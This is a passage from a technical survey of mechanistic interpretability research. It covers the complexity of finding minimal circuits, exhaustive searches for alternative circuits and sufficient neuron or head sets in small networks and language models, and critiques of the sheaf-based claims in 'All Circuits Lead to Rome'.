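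The size limit u makes the second problem in the table hard. Every faithful circuit with at most u neurons contains a subset-minimal one, so the first two questions always have the same answer, and the Σ₂ᵖ result for the first also applies to the second. Without a size limit, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit with one test per neuron if faithfulness is monotone. But faithfulness need not be monotone when neurons are deleted, so greedy deletion does not settle the third problem.

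Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness using the clique problem, which asks whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. They convert any such question into one about circuits in a neural network, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also solve the clique problem quickly.

The problem remains hard even when restricted to small circuits or shallow networks. A network of 144 neurons has about 481 million possible five-neuron circuits, and each neuron added to the circuit size multiplies that number by a large factor. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can confine the resulting growth in running time to a factor that depends only on the circuit's size and the network's depth.

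Their results also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, even if it can take longer for smaller percentages. They rule out three kinds of randomised or usually correct algorithms as well. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation does not by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

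These results concern the worst case. A particular trained network could have a structure that makes its smallest circuit easy to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. Their NP-completeness result is also of some practical use, because it means the problem for a single input can be translated into a logical satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. Researchers interested in a small set of neurons can also check whether the network still works after removing each possible combination of them, which takes about a million tests for 20 neurons.

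Similar results for input features came earlier. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether some set of at most k features is enough to determine a prediction. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons but can be solved in polynomial time for a perceptron, which has no hidden layers. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Even for a single input, the feature problem is probably harder than the circuit problem, because checking a set of features means considering every possible value of the other features.

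Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when a system can do without an input, such as a sensor reading, and still make the same decisions. This work also concerns inputs rather than internal components. Even checking whether a single input can be dropped is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no counterexample. The results help explain when a minimal set is unique, though they do not extend those of Adolfi and colleagues to new circuit problems.

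When every combination of input values is possible, only one minimal set of features is sufficient for every input. If some combinations never occur, there may be several such sets. For example, if two sensors always agree, either can replace the other. Deciding whether any of these sets fits within a size limit is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Simas also tested a digit classifier whose input consists of 16 image blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary when every combination of block values was allowed.

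The uniqueness argument also applies when all the components are in one layer, every combination of their outputs can occur, and a circuit must match the model exactly whatever values the other components take. Let C and D be two faithful circuits, and let s and t be two inputs that give the same outputs on the components that C and D share. Some input r then matches s on C and t on all the other components, so it also matches t on D. The model gives the same output for r as for s because C is faithful, and the same output as for t because D is faithful. The shared components therefore determine the output, so they form a faithful circuit too. This means there is only one subset-minimal circuit.

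This argument doesn't cover duplicate components, because their outputs always agree and some combinations of outputs therefore never occur. It also holds only for an exact match. In the example with 26 independent components, every combination of outputs can occur, but a tolerance of 10% allows 325 smallest circuits.

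## Exhaustive searches for alternative circuits and component sets

Worst-case results limit how many minimal circuits a network could have, but finding out how many a trained network does have requires a search. Senthil Kumar's exhaustive tests looked for removable parts inside circuits already found, so they could not reveal an alternative circuit elsewhere in the network. Two other studies checked every candidate in a wider pool. One counts circuits in whole networks of a few neurons. The other covers every subset of 12 selected neurons in language models, but it counts something other than circuits.

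### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation meets the chosen criteria. They defined an explanation as a circuit, which is where the computation happens, and an algorithm, which is what the circuit computes, written as logic gates such as AND and OR. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to test every candidate circuit and algorithm.

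One worked example of an exhaustive search uses a network that has learned XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. Running each candidate circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, revealed 85 that computed XOR without error.

Each of these 85 circuits also had many valid interpretations, with an average of 535.8 per circuit and a total of 45,543. An interpretation labels each of a neuron's activation values as 0 or 1, which turns the neuron into a logic gate. It is valid if the gates, wired together in the same way as the neurons, always match them.

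A smaller example, which is not theirs, shows where such numbers come from. Let h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and let the output be h1 − 2·h2, which is XOR:

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the values 1 and 2 of h1 both count as "true", h1 is an OR gate. h2 is an AND gate, and the output is true when h1 is true and h2 is false. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on h1 makes it a NOR gate, and the same swap on h2 makes it a NAND gate, so there are four interpretations. If two identical neurons replace h1, each can be read as OR, or as AND if only the value 2 counts as true, provided that at least one is OR. That gives three combinations, and label swaps on the three neurons multiply them by eight, for 24 interpretations. Most of the 24 differ only in labelling, so a large number of interpretations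 need not mean an equally large number of algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied a neuron's activation from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect mappings from algorithms to neurons. They required the mappings, but not the circuits, to be minimal.

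### Size, training and task

In networks with two hidden layers of k neurons, the median number of circuit-interpretation pairs rose from 38 at k = 2 to about 910,000 at k = 5. No network had exactly one such pair. The medians are lower bounds because, to keep the search manageable, Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

Training a network on up to four Boolean functions at once reduced the number of circuits but did not produce a unique one. Changing how low the loss had to fall before training stopped, skewing the training data and adding noise did not produce uniqueness either. In the comparison of training with and without noise, networks averaged 28.6 perfect circuits in one condition and 52.3 in the other. The researchers also searched a small part of a network trained on handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits.

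The 30% limit was meant to save computing time, not to favor small circuits. A full search of one network without the limit found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. The paper considers whether preferring sparse explanations would single out one of them and concludes that it would not.

### Circuits inside other circuits

The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so some may contain others, which affects what the count means. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the CPU fail. Of the 16 combinations of these four faults, 12 bring the server down, but only four of those are minimal: the power supply alone, the two disks, and either disk with the CPU. The other eight add unnecessary faults to one of these four. Tsui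 and colleagues therefore count only minimal sets.

Irrelevant connections can also inflate the number of circuits. Suppose a network has exactly one subset-minimal circuit and seven connections that never affect the output. Each of the seven can be kept or deleted, so there are 2^7 = 128 perfect circuits, all containing the same minimal circuit. Each additional connection of this kind doubles the number.

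Méloux and colleagues do not report how many of their 85 perfect circuits are cores, meaning circuits that contain no other perfect circuit, and the number cannot be worked out from the total. Suppose that adding neurons to a perfect circuit always gave another perfect circuit. If there were only one core, the perfect circuits would then be exactly the sets that contain it, and their number would be a power of two. Since 85 is not a power of two, there would have to be at least two cores. But in general, adding neurons can make a perfect circuit fail, so the other 84 circuits could all contain the same core.

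*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study that also used small perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, suggests that nesting is common in some networks. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with a growing number of redundant circuits around it.

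The enumeration shows that more than one circuit can have zero error, but it does not establish how many of them are real alternatives, because some may be nested inside others. Nesting does not affect the finding about interpretations, since the hundreds of valid interpretations all describe the same circuit and are alternatives to each other.

### All subsets of twelve neurons

Enumerating every circuit in a language model is impossible, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all of them on questions like one from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change and whether removing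 other neurons could also cause it.

The test questions take two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model could solve. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer, here "Scar" minus "Simba".

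For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, half by their measured effect on the margin and half by an estimate of that effect. The experiment overwrote their activations at the end of the question with the values they take when the question is who the film's main character is. A set of neurons flips the answer if overwriting it makes "Simba" more probable than "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
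|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping set, *Lion King* chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping set, range over flipped chains | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group of 12 neurons was rarely needed to flip an answer. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two sets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer.

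The evidence for disjoint sets is weaker than the evidence for small sets. Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from the logits without checking what the models would write. Yavuz did check four sets of four neurons on the *Lion King* chain in Qwen3-1.7B. Each made the model write "Simba", but all four shared the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint. Rounding in the models' arithmetic also caused errors of up to 0.5 logits, and some chains may have had margins as low as 1, so a few sets near the threshold could be misclassified.

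### Changing an answer and producing it

Even if all of these disjoint sets are real, they are not alternative circuits, because a flipping set only has to spoil or redirect the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. A circuit has to do the task with the rest of the model knocked out.

Disjoint sets of units can each break a task or change its answer even when the network has only one circuit for that task. In a chain where u1 feeds u2 and u2 feeds u3, the only circuit is {u1, u2, u3}. Knocking out any one unit breaks the task, so {u1}, {u2} and {u3} are three disjoint breaking sets. Overwriting any one unit with its value from another question makes the chain output that question's answer. Counting disjoint answer-changing sets as separate mechanisms would therefore give three mechanisms instead of one.

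The opposite mistake is also possible when P and Q can each do the task alone. They are then two circuits with no shared components, but every breaking set has to contain both, so no two breaking sets are disjoint.

| Network | Subset-minimal circuits | Minimal breaking sets | Most breaking sets that are disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, u2, u3 in series | {u1, u2, u3} | {u1}, {u2}, {u3} | 3 |
| P or Q | {P}, {Q} | {P, Q} | 1 |
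| Two chains | {a1, a2}, {b1, b2} | {a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1}, {a2, b2} | 2 |

If the standard is monotone, every circuit shares at least one component with every breaking set, which is the duality behind blocking sets. Three disjoint breaking sets therefore mean that every circuit has at least three components. They give no information about how many circuits there are.

Yavuz's neurons probably do not form a series, though. In a series, overwriting a second unit would add nothing to the effect of overwriting the first, but here the effects roughly add up. The sum of the single-neuron effects, reduced by about a fifth, predicts the effect of overwriting a subset with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90 in the three models. This is consistent with neurons that act in parallel and push the answer in the same direction.

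If effects add up, whether disjoint flipping sets exist depends largely on the margin. Suppose six neurons each lower the margin by 1 when overwritten. With a margin of 2.5, any three of them flip the answer, so the six form two disjoint flipping sets. If the margin is 3.5 and the neurons' effects are unchanged, a flip takes four neurons, and any two sets of four share at least two neurons.

This may explain a pattern Yavuz found when comparing chains. Disjoint flipping sets appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only four of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest margins and the fewest disjoint sets. Yavuz calls the analysis exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen3-1.7B results, and the chains differ in more than their margins. Under the simple additive account, an intervention has little to overcome when the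 model is not confident, and the disjoint sets appear because the intervention is about twice as strong as needed. They would then not be evidence of redundancy in how the model finds the answer.

Overwriting also does more than remove information. Across the chains, it typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. Part of this effect is general disruption, since overwriting with activations from an unrelated chain also lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent the intermediate answer exclusively, and states that the minimal sets are not the model's circuit.

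### When zeroing and resampling disagree

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that a set of neurons can change a score without carrying information about the question. The experiment used a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten two-option questions about countries' capitals. Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero.

Zeroing all 12 neurons reduced the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the same group on ten new questions reduced the margin by 24%. By the usual checks, this group matters for naming capitals.

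Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin did not change. The activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their own average by 0.12. Resampling therefore left the signal from these neurons almost unchanged, while zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that later parts of the model depend on, as the zero knockout did in the small example with max(0, u − 3).

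For each question, these neurons also contained between 15 and 306 minimal subsets that produced at least half of the group's effect, and eight of the ten questions had disjoint subsets. A subset search can thus find many "alternatives" within a group that shows no sign of distinguishing one capital from another. In the two-step chains in Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, resampling a comparable group selected by zeroing caused about as large a loss as zeroing it, so the two knockouts can agree.

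### Searches over attention heads

In a third exhaustive study, *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much less variety. The study again used the indirect object task, with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from each other only in the random seed used for training. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects.

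Each test used a pair of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and so have different answers. The researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last word with their outputs from the other sentence. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the other sentence's answer in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models, and in every model only one set of that size worked. For the five models, a test of all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads confirmed this. A larger set that does not contain the smallest one could still work. "Sufficient" here again means able to change the answer while the other heads keep running. The two or three heads could not do the task alone.

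The result also depends on the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, the smallest sets in the five models have two or three heads. In one of these models, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, although accuracy on the task barely changed. The size of the smallest set can also differ between networks trained for the same task. Among 30 small recurrent networks that all tracked the parity of a binary sequence perfectly, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one. However, these differences between networks do not show that any one network has several circuits.

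Testing every subset does not remove sampling error. He et al. set the threshold half a percentage point above the success rate of the best set, so that no set truly passed. At least one set appeared to pass 38% of the time when they estimated the success rates from 100 sentence pairs, and 16% of the time with 2,000 pairs. Choosing K freely biases the minimality test in the same way.

In models of a realistic size, researchers looking for sets of components that can do the task on their own have to sample sets rather than check every one. Tsui and colleagues trained a search program to propose circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, for questions from a multiple-choice exam. They replaced the activations of components outside each proposed circuit with activations from another question on the same subject. They counted a circuit only if it was locally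 minimal and this replacement changed the model's output distribution less than a fifth as much as replacing every component's activations did.

The search found 14 circuits for the first exam subject, 10 for the second and 8 for the third, with median sizes of 55, 67 and 49 components. Only 7 of the 189 components used in the first subject's circuits appeared in all 14. For the other two subjects, 15 of 230 and 10 of 136 components appeared in every circuit. Some of these circuits may still contain groups of components that could be removed, but they are much better evidence of alternatives than disjoint flipping sets, because each circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour when all other components are replaced.

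## Distinct circuits for the same task in language models

The circuits that Tsui and colleagues found for each exam subject shared only a few components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for such differences directly, by finding one circuit and then looking for another that reuses as little of it as possible. The researchers ran this search mainly on GPT-2 small, with the indirect object task, several grammar tasks and the docstring task. They conclude that a task has no single circuit, but some of their results suggest that many of their circuits share a small core.

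### Sheaves

The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are sheaves, which *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines as parts of a network that can still do the task when everything outside them contributes zero. That paper's sheaves can leave out individual weights as well as edges, but the ones in this study leave out only edges. Here F is accuracy, which for the indirect object task is the share of sentences in which the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

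Wang and colleagues objected to zero knockouts, which also gave them noisy results. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the sheaf work, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite, that other knockouts leave too much of the original signal in place. On the indirect object task, they compared what each edge carries before and after a knockout, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.943 for mean knockouts and 0.996 for values taken from an altered version of the same sentence. They also tested a circuit found by ACDC, an automated search that uses such replacements. Its accuracy was 51.6%, barely better than guessing, when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

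The similarity figures don't settle the argument, because a knockout that removed only the information about names would also leave the vectors very similar. Two sentences that differ only in their names should produce nearly the same activity in most of the network.

### A search that penalises reuse

The search gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e and keeps the edge with probability σ(l_e) = 1/(1 + exp(−l_e)). The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers l_e, to minimise

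L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap,

where each λ sets the weight of its term. Let E be the set of all edges in the network M, C the sheaf under construction and R the edges found earlier.

- L_fidelity = −Σᵢ log p_C(ŷᵢ | xᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the full model's answer to prompt xᵢ. It is low when the sheaf gives that answer a high probability.
- L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all edges. This is the expected share of the network's edges that the sheaf keeps.
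- L_complete = −Σᵢ Σₖ (1/n) log p_{M∖C}(yₖ | xᵢ), where y₁ to yₙ are the possible answers. It is lowest when the network without the sheaf finds all n answers equally probable.
- L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed only over the edges in R. This is the expected number of reused edges, divided by |E|.

The first three terms come from Yu and colleagues, and the fourth is new. Together, the sparsity and overlap terms add a penalty of λ_s/|E| for keeping a new edge and (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| for reusing an old one, so a reused edge has to bring a larger improvement in fidelity or completeness to be worth keeping.

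The completeness term can work against the overlap term. In the two-chain network, {a1, a2} does the task, but so does the rest of the network, so the completeness term penalises this circuit. The same problem arises under a monotone standard whenever two sheaves A and B share no edges. The network without A still contains all of B, so it can still do the task, and A fails the completeness check. Any two sheaves that both pass under such a standard must therefore share at least one edge, so this search is poorly suited to finding fully separate circuits.

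### Two sheaves for the indirect object task

The search produced two sheaves that both do the task perfectly:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the network's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%.

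This overlap is about twice the chance level, although the paper describes it as close to chance. The percentages in the table imply that the network has about 32,490 edges. Two random sets of the same sizes would share 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,490 ≈ 46 edges on average, for an IoU of 1.9%. The sheaves share 96, even though the search penalised every reused edge. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points gave sheaves of 897 and 971 edges. These shared 292 edges, compared with 27 expected by chance, for an IoU of 18.5%.

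Circuits A and B differ more in their edges than in their nodes. The IoU of their nodes is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of nodes of the same sizes. The edges they share are mostly in the early layers.

The other tasks gave similar results. Across the grammar tasks, such as continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself", the pairs of sheaves had accuracies of 91% to 100% and IoUs of 5.1% to 7.5%. For the docstring task, both accuracies were about 99% or higher and the IoU was 11.0%. If these sheaves were about as large as the average in the researchers' later runs, chance would give IoUs of 0.6% to 1.6%, and the observed overlaps would be roughly four to ten times as large.

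Besides chance, another useful comparison is the overlap between circuits for *different* tasks. The 2024 study by Yu and colleagues measured this for grammar tasks, also without a penalty on reuse. The table shows their figures alongside those from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for two runs on the same task.

| Circuits compared | Edge IoU |
|---|---|
| Gender of "herself" or "himself", two runs | 21.0% |
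| Number of "herself" or "themselves", two runs | 21.1% |
| Number of a noun after "this" or "these", two runs | 22.8% |
| Gender task and "themselves" task | 18.3% |
| "Themselves" task and noun task | 16.2% |
| Gender task and noun task | 14.9% |

The comparison is rough because the 2024 circuits also left out individual weights, but two circuits for the same task overlap only slightly more than two circuits for different tasks. Much of this overlap probably comes from edges that the search keeps for any of these tasks. A low IoU between two sheaves could therefore reflect differences in these general-purpose edges rather than in how the sheaves pick out the right answer.

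### Twenty sheaves and what they share

The researchers then ran the search 20 times on the indirect object task, with the penalty. The sheaves had 929 edges on average and an average accuracy of 99.6%, and the least accurate still scored 98.8%. The number of edges common to all of them fell as they added more sheaves:

| Sheaves found | Edges in all of them | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|
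| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 16 | 11 | 6,732 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

The final ratio, 11/7,382, is 0.15%. The researchers take this as evidence that the sheaves do not converge on a common core, but a comparison with random sets suggests otherwise. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 14,300 different edges, almost twice as many as the sheaves do. The expected number of edges common to all 20 random sets would be less than 10^−26, so the 11 common edges cannot be a coincidence. Adding the last four sheaves did not remove any of the 11.

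These 11 edges are also over 90% accurate when run alone, with everything else set to zero. The ratio of shared edges to all edges can be low even when such a core exists, because every unnecessary edge in any sheaf increases the total. If 11 edges did the task and each search added 900 others at random, the ratio would be even lower than 0.15%.

The sheaves may well contain many unnecessary edges. The sparsity term pushes the search towards small sheaves, but the search does not check whether each remaining edge is needed, so a sheaf may not be locally minimal.

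The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, another small language model. Its 20 sheaves shared 39 of 11,470 edges. But these sheaves were more than twice as large as those in GPT-2 small and averaged only 79.6% accuracy on the indirect object task, so they are weaker evidence of alternative circuits.

### The three-edge sheaf

An exhaustive search within the 11-edge core turned up a much smaller sheaf. Its three edges form a single path:

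input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output.

The second edge enters the head through its value input. An attention head has query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, and a value input, which determines what it passes on from there. The graph treats these inputs as separate nodes.

This path alone gets 86.7% of the sentences right. The full model gets all of them right because the researchers kept only sentences on which it succeeds. The path is therefore a faithful circuit at a tolerance of 14 percentage points, and all 20 sheaves contain it.

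The researchers also removed these edges from the full model, leaving everything else running. The edges are labeled e1, e2 and e3 here, in order from input to output.

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| e1 | 99.9% |
| e2 | 99.9% |
| e3 | 99.8% |
| e1 and e2 | 31.3% |
| e1 and e3 | 31.4% |
| e2 and e3 | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Here the minimality test treats the whole network as the circuit. With K empty, removing e1 changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. With K = {e2}, removing e1 lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 31.3%, so e1 has a minimality score of 68.6 points. The other two edges also score more than 68 points when K contains one other edge of the path. All three edges pass the test easily, but none is necessary, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

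When the path runs alone, its three edges are in series, so all three are necessary because removing any one cuts the only route from input to output. The paper says that removing a single edge within the three-edge sheaf leaves performance essentially unchanged, but the supporting measurements come from the full model.

The drop in accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6% after the second removal is hard to explain and needs an independent check. Removing e3 already breaks the path, so removing e2 as well can matter only through the head's effect on later components. The paper does not explain why this would lower accuracy so much. The final accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one.

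If it holds, it also weakens the completeness check. Removing these three edges alone makes the full model fail, so any sheaf that contains them can pass the check regardless of what its other 900 or so edges do.

The researchers tested whether the model could do the task without the path. Removing all three of its edges from the sheaves they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search that excluded these edges found no sheaf with accuracy above 80%. The path as a unit therefore seems hard to replace on the task as a whole.

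They did find alternatives after splitting the task by whether the answer is the first or second name. In "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", for example, it is the second. For each kind of sentence separately, the search found sparse sheaves that performed well without any of the three edges. The researchers conclude that the path seems indispensable only when the two kinds are mixed.

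However, the task is easier with only one kind of sentence. A circuit that always chose the second name would be right on every sentence of the first kind without detecting which name is repeated, but it would score 50% on an equal mix of the two kinds. Testing each of these sheaves on the other kind of sentence would show whether it relies on such a shortcut.

### How a head that suppresses names can find the right one

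Head 10.7 is an odd choice for a circuit that does this task, because it normally lowers the right answer's logit. It is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on ordinary text and found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

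They also examined essentially the same path as the three-edge sheaf, from a word through the first MLP block and the head's values to the output. For 84.7% of the model's vocabulary, the word the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not explain how this path can favour the right name, but the path's structure suggests an answer. None of the three edges enters the head's query or key input, so the head has no information about where to attend. It should therefore attend equally to every word so far and lower each name's score once per occurrence. In the Mary and John example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If each occurrence lowers the score of "John" by c_J and that of "Mary" by c_M, the correct name, "Mary", scores higher whenever 2c_J > c_M. Even a very small lead is enough, because accuracy does not depend on its size. The path would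 fail only when the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John", which could be why its accuracy falls short of 100%.

In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the right answer's score. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, the corresponding head attends to the subject instead, which lowers the wrong answer's score and helps with the task. Whether a suppressing head helps or harms therefore depends on where it attends, and setting the rest of the network to zero removes the signals that control its attention.

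If this explanation is right, the three-edge sheaf outputs the name that occurs less often, and the intact model does not use head 10.7 in this way. Adding an opening sentence that mentions Mary twice would test the explanation. "Mary" would then occur three times and "John" twice, so the sheaf should output "John", although the correct answer would still be "Mary".

A circuit found by zeroing may thus reveal something the model's weights can do but the model does not normally do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes its sheaves as already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Running each sheaf with the rest of the network silent cannot establish that the sheaves are active in normal operation. Head 10.7 is active in the intact model, but there it pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

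### The counting argument

The researchers also expect many circuits for one task on theoretical grounds, because sums of many small contributions must often nearly coincide. Suppose a network has 20 edges, each of which adds a whole number from 1 to 100 to the score. The edges have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets, but each subset's sum is a whole number from 0 to 2,000. With at most 2,001 possible sums, at least 525 subsets must share the same sum. Removing the edges that two of these subsets have in common lowers both sums equally, which leaves two disjoint subsets with the same sum.

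The proof extends this idea to a transformer:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to every logit on every prompt, so that a circuit's logits depend on the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, and their summed contributions to any logit then differ by at most δ.
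3. Count how many circuits of that size overlap heavily with any given one. If the average cell contains more circuits than this, some cell contains two with a low overlap.
4. A circuit gives the same answers as the model if its logits differ from the model's by less than half the model's smallest margin between its top two answers.

The proof's first step assumes that an edge contributes the same amount regardless of which other edges are active. This can be a good approximation for small changes to the full model, but the sheaves omit more than 95% of its edges. The proof also leaves out the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the running sum and so make each edge's effect depend on the others.

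The proof has a larger gap between its second and fourth steps. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but not necessarily with the model. In the example with 20 edges, the full network's score is the sum of all 20 contributions, which are all positive, so no other subset has the same sum, even if many subsets share lower sums. If some contributions were negative, a smaller subset could match the full score, but the counting argument wouldn't guarantee it. The proof assumes that the logits of every pruned circuit stay close to the model's, which is a large part of what has to be proved.

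The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows, because two circuits have to agree on all of them. With two prompts, the 20-edge example has up to 2,001² = 4,004,001 pairs of sums, more than the number of subsets. The proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each attention head and MLP block, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and about 9 × 10^46 subsets. Even if each prompt had a single relevant score with only ten distinguishable levels, 47 prompts would allow 10^47 combinations, which is more than the number of subsets. On the finer graph from the experiments, with sheaves of average size, the same calculation guarantees a coincidence for up to about 1,800 prompts. Beyond these limits, counting alone no longer proves that coincidences exist, but they can still be common because sums tend to cluster around middle values.

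### Small sufficient sets for single tokens

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, looked for alternatives on a much smaller scale, one predicted token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. A set of components is sufficient for a prediction if the model outputs the same token when every component outside the set is set to zero at the position where the prediction is made, while all earlier positions run normally.

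The search first takes components in order of their contribution to the prediction, largest first, stopping once removing them changes the predicted token. If this set alone does not produce the right token, the search adds components that feed into it until it does. It then deletes components until no single one can be removed, so the final set is locally minimal.

Oskin sampled 150 predictions and excluded the 12% for which the model still produced the same token with every component at that position set to zero. For 115 of the rest, the search found a set of components that reproduced the token, with a median size of eight. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so for only 7% of predictions.

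To test whether these sets were unique, Oskin repeated the search from random starting sets. It succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual start. Where both searches succeeded, the two sets had an IoU of 0.31, against 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. About half of the pairs shared at least half their members, but a fifth shared none.

Those disjoint pairs are stronger evidence of real alternatives than the low overlap between sheaves of a thousand edges, because every member of a locally minimal set matters within that set. Idle components therefore cannot explain why the two sets in a pair differ.

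But these sets are not circuits for a task, because each has to produce only one token in one context. A circuit for the indirect object task has to choose between names across many sentences. When Oskin kept the same components running in a different context with a different correct token, 7% of the sets still produced the original token and 89% produced neither that token nor the correct one, so at most 4% gave the right answer.

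The sets' small size does not seem to depend on zeroing. When Oskin replaced the missing components with a linear estimate of what each layer normally passes on, a simpler version of the search needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when they were set to zero. This comparison did not test whether disjoint sets would be as common without zeroing.

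## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits for the same task can overlap very little without being separate mechanisms. Each could be half of one redundant mechanism, the standard for accepting a circuit could be too loose, or the search could have chosen arbitrarily between edges that hardly matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* favors a different explanation, that several separate mechanisms are active at once. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

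### Both arms of an OR gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute much of the variation between circuits to redundancy that the usual knockouts miss. They describe circuits in terms of gates. Two components A1 and A2 that both feed B form an AND gate when B needs both, an OR gate when either is enough, and an ADDER gate when their effects add up.

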